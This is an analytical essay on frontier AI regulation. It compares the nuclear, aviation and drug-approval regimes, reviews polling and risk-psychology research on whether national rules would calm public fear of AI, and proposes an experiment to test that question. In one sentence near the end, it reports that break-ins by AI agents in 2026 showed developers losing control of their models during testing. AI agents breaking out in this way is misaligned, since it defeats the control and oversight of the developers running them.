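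*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that aviation and nuclear power show how industry bodies can make frontier AI safer by using the companies' own expertise. The nearest equivalent to the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the Frontier Model Forum, which most major frontier developers have joined. Lawfare points out that the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and proposes a supervised body like the one that polices American stockbrokers.

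AI developers also compete much more directly than the utilities did. In the 1980s most utilities had a local monopoly, so an engineer from an Ohio utility could inspect a plant in Georgia without the two companies competing for customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a direct rival's secrets.

Public support for nuclear power has not closely followed its safety record. In Gallup's polls, support fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, although American plants had no serious accident in those years. It was back at 61 percent in 2025. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan may have contributed to the fall, but Gallup pointed to low energy prices, which made nuclear power seem less necessary.

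### Medicines and approval before sale

Early federal drug law mostly punished sellers after they had sold a bad product. In 1916 government chemists tested a "snake oil" liniment and found it was mainly mineral oil. The seller, Clark Stanley, paid a $20 fine, according to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. In 1937 a company sold a new antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for safety, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before selling it.

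Since 1962 companies have also had to prove that a drug works. They usually test it on animals and then on progressively larger groups of people. The FDA examines the results and can refuse to approve the drug if the evidence is weak.

Thalidomide is the best-known example of harm that the FDA prevented. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave the sedative to pregnant women, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. In the United States, an FDA examiner named Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data, and the FDA did not approve the drug until 1998, for a complication of leprosy. Far fewer American babies were affected, and most of their mothers had received samples or taken the drug abroad. But this is one case, and a less stubborn examiner might have approved the drug under the same law.

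Delay can also harm patients. Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the decline began before 1962 and also occurred in Britain, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

Better evidence comes from a later change. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency began working to deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the faster approvals and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. These estimates strongly support hiring more reviewers. They support deadlines less strongly, because Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more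 likely to have serious safety problems later. Someone reviewing an AI system in 30 or 45 days would work under similar pressure.

Supporters of an "FDA for AI" like the incentive that approval creates. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies obey the law because they otherwise cannot sell their drugs, whereas large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges the government to seriously consider approval for frontier models, but recommends putting several other measures in place first.

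### Where the comparisons with AI fail

All four industries have a better idea than AI developers of what they are testing for. Auditors have accounting standards, and drug researchers can count how many patients recover. After the events of June 2026, the Cato Institute objected that with frontier models, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". An approval agency could still refuse the models that worried it most, but it would have trouble explaining why it accepted the others.

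Carpenter has spent much of his career studying the FDA but is cautious about copying it. In *An FDA for AI*, he and Ezell argue that the FDA's approach fits AI poorly because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. A drug is one substance with stated uses, whereas a general-purpose model can be used to write a poem or attack a bank, and its abilities change with the tools a customer connects to it. The FDA has authorized hundreds of medical devices that use AI, but each has a specific medical purpose that the agency can test.

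AI systems also change too quickly for a single approval to stay accurate for long. An airliner design may stay in use for decades, and drug trials take years. Anthropic replaced a safeguard on Fable 5 in less than three weeks in June 2026, so an approval given at the start of June would have covered a different system from the one that returned in July. Requiring a new review for every change could delay urgent repairs. A regulator could instead approve a developer's testing and update procedures, as the FAA approves an airline's maintenance program, and then inspect how the developer follows them.

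The small number of developers weakens the evidence but makes supervision easier. David and colleagues could compare 47 reactors, and airlines learn from millions of flights a year, while researchers who study AI rules will have only a few companies to compare. But the government could afford to put examiners inside each company, as the NRC does with the resident inspectors who work at nuclear plants all year.

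Finding those examiners would be harder, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. INPO solved a similar problem by matching the industry's salaries and borrowing its engineers. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, almost ten times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. The FDA uses company fees to pay many of its reviewers. Either method could work for AI, but examiners on loan from a developer would bring knowledge of its rivals back to it, and an agency that relied on fees from five or six companies could not easily afford to lose one of them.

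## Whether national rules would reduce public fear of AI

National rules could make AI safer without making people less afraid of it. Flying became much safer over fifty years, yet one crash near Washington reduced Americans' confidence in it. To judge whether rules would reduce fear of AI, it helps to distinguish concern about AI, support for regulating it, and trust in the federal government to regulate it.

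### What Americans fear and want

In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9 percent felt more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and has hardly changed since. But among adults under 30, it rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

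Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a different pattern. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent. Fear of AI is common, but these two series do not show a steady rise.

Many people fear for jobs, and Pew found that 71 percent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

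Few voters act on these fears. A poll of 3,008 registered voters found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

More Americans support AI regulation than are concerned about AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, 89 percent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. Questions like these are easy to agree with because they mention no drawback, but when Quinnipiac included one, 86 percent still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was lower when pollsters offered a real alternative. Rutgers' *Americans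 Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August, 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about whether to regulate it more. In September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a 22-point partisan gap on the pace of development in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reported a 13-point gap on whether to regulate AI more.

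Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

| | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (September 2026) | 64% | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Want more regulation of AI (October 2026) | 66% | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
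| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (February 2026) | 67% | 74% | 61% | Gottfried and colleagues |

If 66 percent of Americans want more regulation and 67 percent doubt the government's ability to provide it, at least 33 percent must hold both views, though this figure is approximate because the two polls were eight months apart. The views are compatible, just as someone can want a speed limit and still expect the local police not to enforce it.

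Trust also depends on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI. By 2026, under Trump, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats did. AP-NORC (2026) found that over the same two years, the share with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 percent among Democrats. A national framework run by officials whom the president can dismiss might therefore reassure one party's voters and worry the other's, then do the reverse when the presidency changes parties.

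Some designs for national rules might avoid this problem. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. But experts chosen by the companies may not seem independent. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

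### Dread, unfamiliarity and trust

In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described research on why some risks frighten people more than others. People rated hazards such as handguns, X-rays and nuclear power on many characteristics, and two factors explained most of the differences. A hazard scores high on the first factor, which Slovic called dread, if people feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many people at once, and if those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. The second factor is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science.

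These factors can matter more than the number of deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first among 30 risks, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic also found that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want it strictly regulated. Demand for AI rules may therefore come mostly from fear, and it doesn't show whether the rules would relieve that fear.

An AI-designed pathogen would score high on both factors because it could kill thousands of people who never used a chatbot, and nobody has seen one. Unfamiliarity must mean more than lack of experience with AI, since everyday chatbot use teaches people very little about biological weapons. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, but concern did not fall. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of people who use AI every day were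 worried about it, about the same as in the whole population.

Most people cannot judge the dangers of AI themselves, so they have to rely on others. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 students about 25 technologies and activities. For hazards the students knew little about, those who trusted the authorities saw lower risks. For familiar hazards, trust made no significant difference. If this applies to frontier AI, a trusted regulator could reduce fear of it more than fear of familiar hazards such as cars or swimming pools.

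People's views of AI may also shape their trust in its regulators, rather than the other way around. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) studied British attitudes to genetically modified food and concluded that people's trust in the regulators was more a result of their view of the food than a cause of it. A person who already likes AI may similarly assume that its regulators are competent.

In 1993 Slovic described an experiment in which 103 students rated how 45 possible news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only favorable event with a strong effect was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal authority to close the plant. American voters surveyed in June for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly preferred AI systems that people can shut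 down, though the institute campaigns for such safeguards. The students were only predicting their own reactions, but the experiment suggests that a power to stop a model would reassure people more than another report or pledge.

### Telling people that an AI system is certified

The most direct way to test whether rules calm people is to tell a random half of a group that an AI system has passed some check, then compare the two halves' reactions. Several experiments like this have had mixed results.

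Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. But people who see both versions can often guess which answer the researchers expect. In interviews, participants thought a label could do more to ease worries about privacy than worries about whether the AI worked.

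*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found that a trust seal generally had no effect, increasing trust only among participants who trusted the institution that issued it. If the same is true of federal certification, it would do least to reassure the two-thirds of Americans who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI.

Kleizen and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the effect of rules themselves. In two experiments, they told members of the public that a government AI project complied with the law, kept a human in charge, had passed checks for discrimination, or met other ethical standards. This information had little or no effect on trust or support. People's existing trust in government, trust in AI and privacy concerns predicted their answers much better.

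Research on vaccines gives a more precise estimate of how much official approval affects people's choices. Kreps and colleagues (2020) asked 1,971 American adults to choose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. People were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine if it had full approval from the Food and Drug Administration instead of emergency authorization. Raising the vaccine's effectiveness from 50 to 90 percent had a much larger effect, 16 points. The comparison understates the effect of approval, because emergency authorization is also a federal check.

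Together, these experiments suggest that hearing about a check has a small effect at best, and that the effect depends on who did the checking. But each experiment concerns a single product or project. A patient might trust a certified hospital chatbot and still fear what a terrorist could do with a frontier model. I know of no reason to assume that reassurance about one would carry over to the other.

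### Evidence from real rules

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for their 2025 study of trust in AI. About 70 percent thought AI needed regulation, and 43 percent thought existing laws were adequate. About four in five Americans said they would be more willing to trust AI if suitable laws and policies were in place. People often cite large international surveys like this one as evidence that regulation builds trust, but these Americans were predicting their own feelings, which people do badly, and each could imagine an ideal law.

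In the same study, about 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies, even though many advanced economies had stricter or more developed rules. This is a reason to doubt that national rules would reduce fear, but the gap may have other causes. Emerging economies may have more to gain from AI, and people there may answer survey questions more positively.

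In the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly survey of about 30 countries, an average of 54 percent of people said they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore had the highest share, at 81 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), yet it has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks for AI. The European Union passed the most comprehensive AI law in the world, but in Ipsos's 2024 survey, when almost none of the law applied yet, only 36 percent of people in the Netherlands thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. General trust in government probably explains more of the difference between countries than the strictness of their AI rules.

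Changes in American policy offer another rough test. Pew measured concern at 52 percent in the summer of 2023, before Biden's executive order, 51 percent in 2024, while the order was in force, and 50 percent in 2025, after Trump revoked it. Concern was 52 percent in the 2026 survey, taken in the last week of June while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline by order of the Commerce Department. Either these events made no difference to public fear or their effects canceled out. Most people had probably never heard of Biden's reporting rule, so it could not have reassured them.

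At least one government rule seems to have reduced fear of a technology. In July 2016 Vermont began requiring labels on genetically engineered food. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared attitudes there with those in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared, and found that opposition to such food fell by 19 percent in Vermont. The evidence is imperfect because the Vermont and national figures came from different surveys. Congress also preempted the Vermont law within weeks, which left little time to observe its effects.

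### When a precaution becomes a warning

A rule can also increase fear. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) gave people short texts about mobile phone radiation, some of which described precautions such as stricter exposure limits or keeping transmitters away from sensitive places. Reading about the precautions made people more concerned and reduced their trust in public health protection, even though public health officials often hope such measures will reassure people.

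Wiedemann and a larger group of researchers repeated the test in nine countries and published the results in 2013. The effects were weaker and varied between countries, so hearing about precautions does not reliably alarm people. But the researchers found no evidence that it makes people less worried.

This is probably because people learn two things from a precaution, that a danger exists and that somebody is dealing with it. Which matters more should depend on what they already believed. Suppose a hospital tells patients that federal experts have tested whether its chatbot would help someone make pathogens. A patient who had never considered this possibility would learn of a new danger, while one who was already worried about it would learn mainly that someone had checked.

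This gives some reason to expect a better result for AI than for mobile phones. Many people in the radiation experiments probably had few worries about phone masts beforehand, whereas 73 percent of Americans already have some concern that AI could threaten human survival. A law against catastrophic risk would not alert those Americans to a new danger, but it might alarm the 25 percent who have little or no such concern.

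Whether a precaution gives people control over the risk also matters. Vermont's labels gave shoppers more control by letting them avoid genetically engineered food, and lack of control is a large part of what Slovic meant by dread. A limit on radiation from a phone mast gives the people who live beside it no such choice. Most rules for frontier models are more like the radiation limit than the label, because nobody can opt out of a pathogen or an attack on the power grid. Labels on AI-made images and a right to human review might calm people more than pre-release testing does, even though testing could prevent far more deaths.

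People also need to know whether a precaution is enough. Telling them that a model is being tested because its abilities are unknown is honest, but it mostly communicates uncertainty. They have a reason to worry less when they learn that testers found a flaw, the developer fixed it, and the attack no longer works. Officials have so far given the public very little information about such fixes because the federal review of hacking abilities is unpublished.

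Finally, a rule that addresses the wrong fear may not reduce public fear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 41 percent of employed Americans were worried about losing their jobs or working hours to AI. A frontier safety law would not address that worry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Americans are about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

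### Is less fear a proper aim?

Too much fear can be dangerous. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. If exaggerated fear of AI kept patients from using a tool that finds cancers earlier, calming them could save lives. Governments would then have a good reason to reduce fear, provided they used accurate information.

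Fear of frontier AI may not be exaggerated, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey, and the responses are judgments rather than measurements. But the respondents know more than most people about weapons and cyberattacks. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 also showed that developers could lose control of their models during ordinary testing.

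A government that tries to calm people before it knows enough can lose their trust, as Britain's did over mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger on camera to show that beef was safe. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans, and more than 170 people in Britain eventually died of it. The official inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, found that ministers had sincerely believed the risk was remote, but it called their "campaign of reassurance" a mistake. It also concluded that the public had less confidence afterward in government statements about risk.

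The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is not worth increasing for its own sake. Trust is an attitude, and it is well placed only when the person or institution being trusted is trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable. People are right to distrust a regulator that lacks these qualities. O'Neill therefore thinks institutions should concentrate on being trustworthy and on giving people evidence they can use to judge for themselves.

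For AI, this means that an inspector's ability to find dangerous flaws matters more than the inspector's popularity. It also means that polls are a poor way to judge a safety law. Concern might fall because developers fixed their models or because the president announced that everything was under control, and answers to Pew's question would not show which had happened.

Public fear also puts pressure on companies and legislators to accept costly rules. That pressure would ease if voters stopped worrying, and it is already weak, since only 6 percent of voters name AI as a top issue. But frightened voters may demand fast, visible measures, such as banning a notorious chatbot, when better laboratory security would protect them more.

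### A study that could settle the question

Nobody has yet tested whether a national law on frontier models would reduce fear. A good experiment would need to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of mentioning the danger. Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups. One would read about the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons, another about a law requiring independent tests for it, another about both, and the last about something unrelated. Everyone would then rate their fear from 0 to 100. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

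| | No mention of the law | Told about the law |
|---|---|---|
| No separate description of the danger | 50 | 54 |
| Told about the danger | 60 | 53 |

Here the law would raise fear by 4 points among people who had not been thinking about bioweapons and lower it by 7 points among those who had. If the experiment had left out the first row, researchers would have concluded that the law was reassuring.

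The study would have to be large because the effects are probably small. Researchers need roughly 16σ²/δ² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ points between them, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is 25 and δ is 3, that is about 1,100 people per group. Detecting a 3-point difference between the law's effects in the two rows takes twice as many people per group, or about 8,900 across all four groups.

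This would still test only what people feel a few minutes after reading about a law. To test a real law's effect, researchers could survey a panel of people before it takes effect and for a year or two afterward. A national law would reach everyone at once, so there would be no unregulated states for comparison. But the researchers could send a randomly chosen half of the panel the audit results as they were published, including the bad ones. If Illinois publishes useful summaries of its audits from 2028, researchers could try this before Congress acts.

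The researchers should record whether people became calmer, and also whether a failed audit worried them and a clean one reassured them. If both results reduced fear equally, people would be responding to the existence of an auditor rather than to what the auditor found.
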